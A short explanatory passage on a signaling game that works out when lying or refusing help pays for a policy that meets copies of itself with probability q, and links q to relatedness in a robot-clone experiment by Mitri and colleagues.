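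In cases between these extremes, k has another meaning. Suppose a policy plays both roles equally often. It meets a copy of itself with probability q and otherwise meets an honest and trusting policy.

1. If the policy lies when healthy, it gains 0.3 as a signaler. As a donor, it loses 0.4 to a lying partner, but only when that partner is a copy. Lying therefore pays if 0.3 > 0.4q, or q < 0.75.
2. If the policy refuses needy signalers, it saves 0.4 as a donor. As a needy signaler, it loses 0.8 whenever it meets a copy. Refusing therefore pays if 0.4 > 0.8q, or q < 0.5.

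These are the running example's two thresholds, with q in place of k. At q = 0.6, the policy gains 0.06 by lying, the same as at k = 0.6. Mitri and colleagues used the same quantity in their experiment with five levels of relatedness, defining relatedness as the probability that a robot receiving a signal was the sender's clone.
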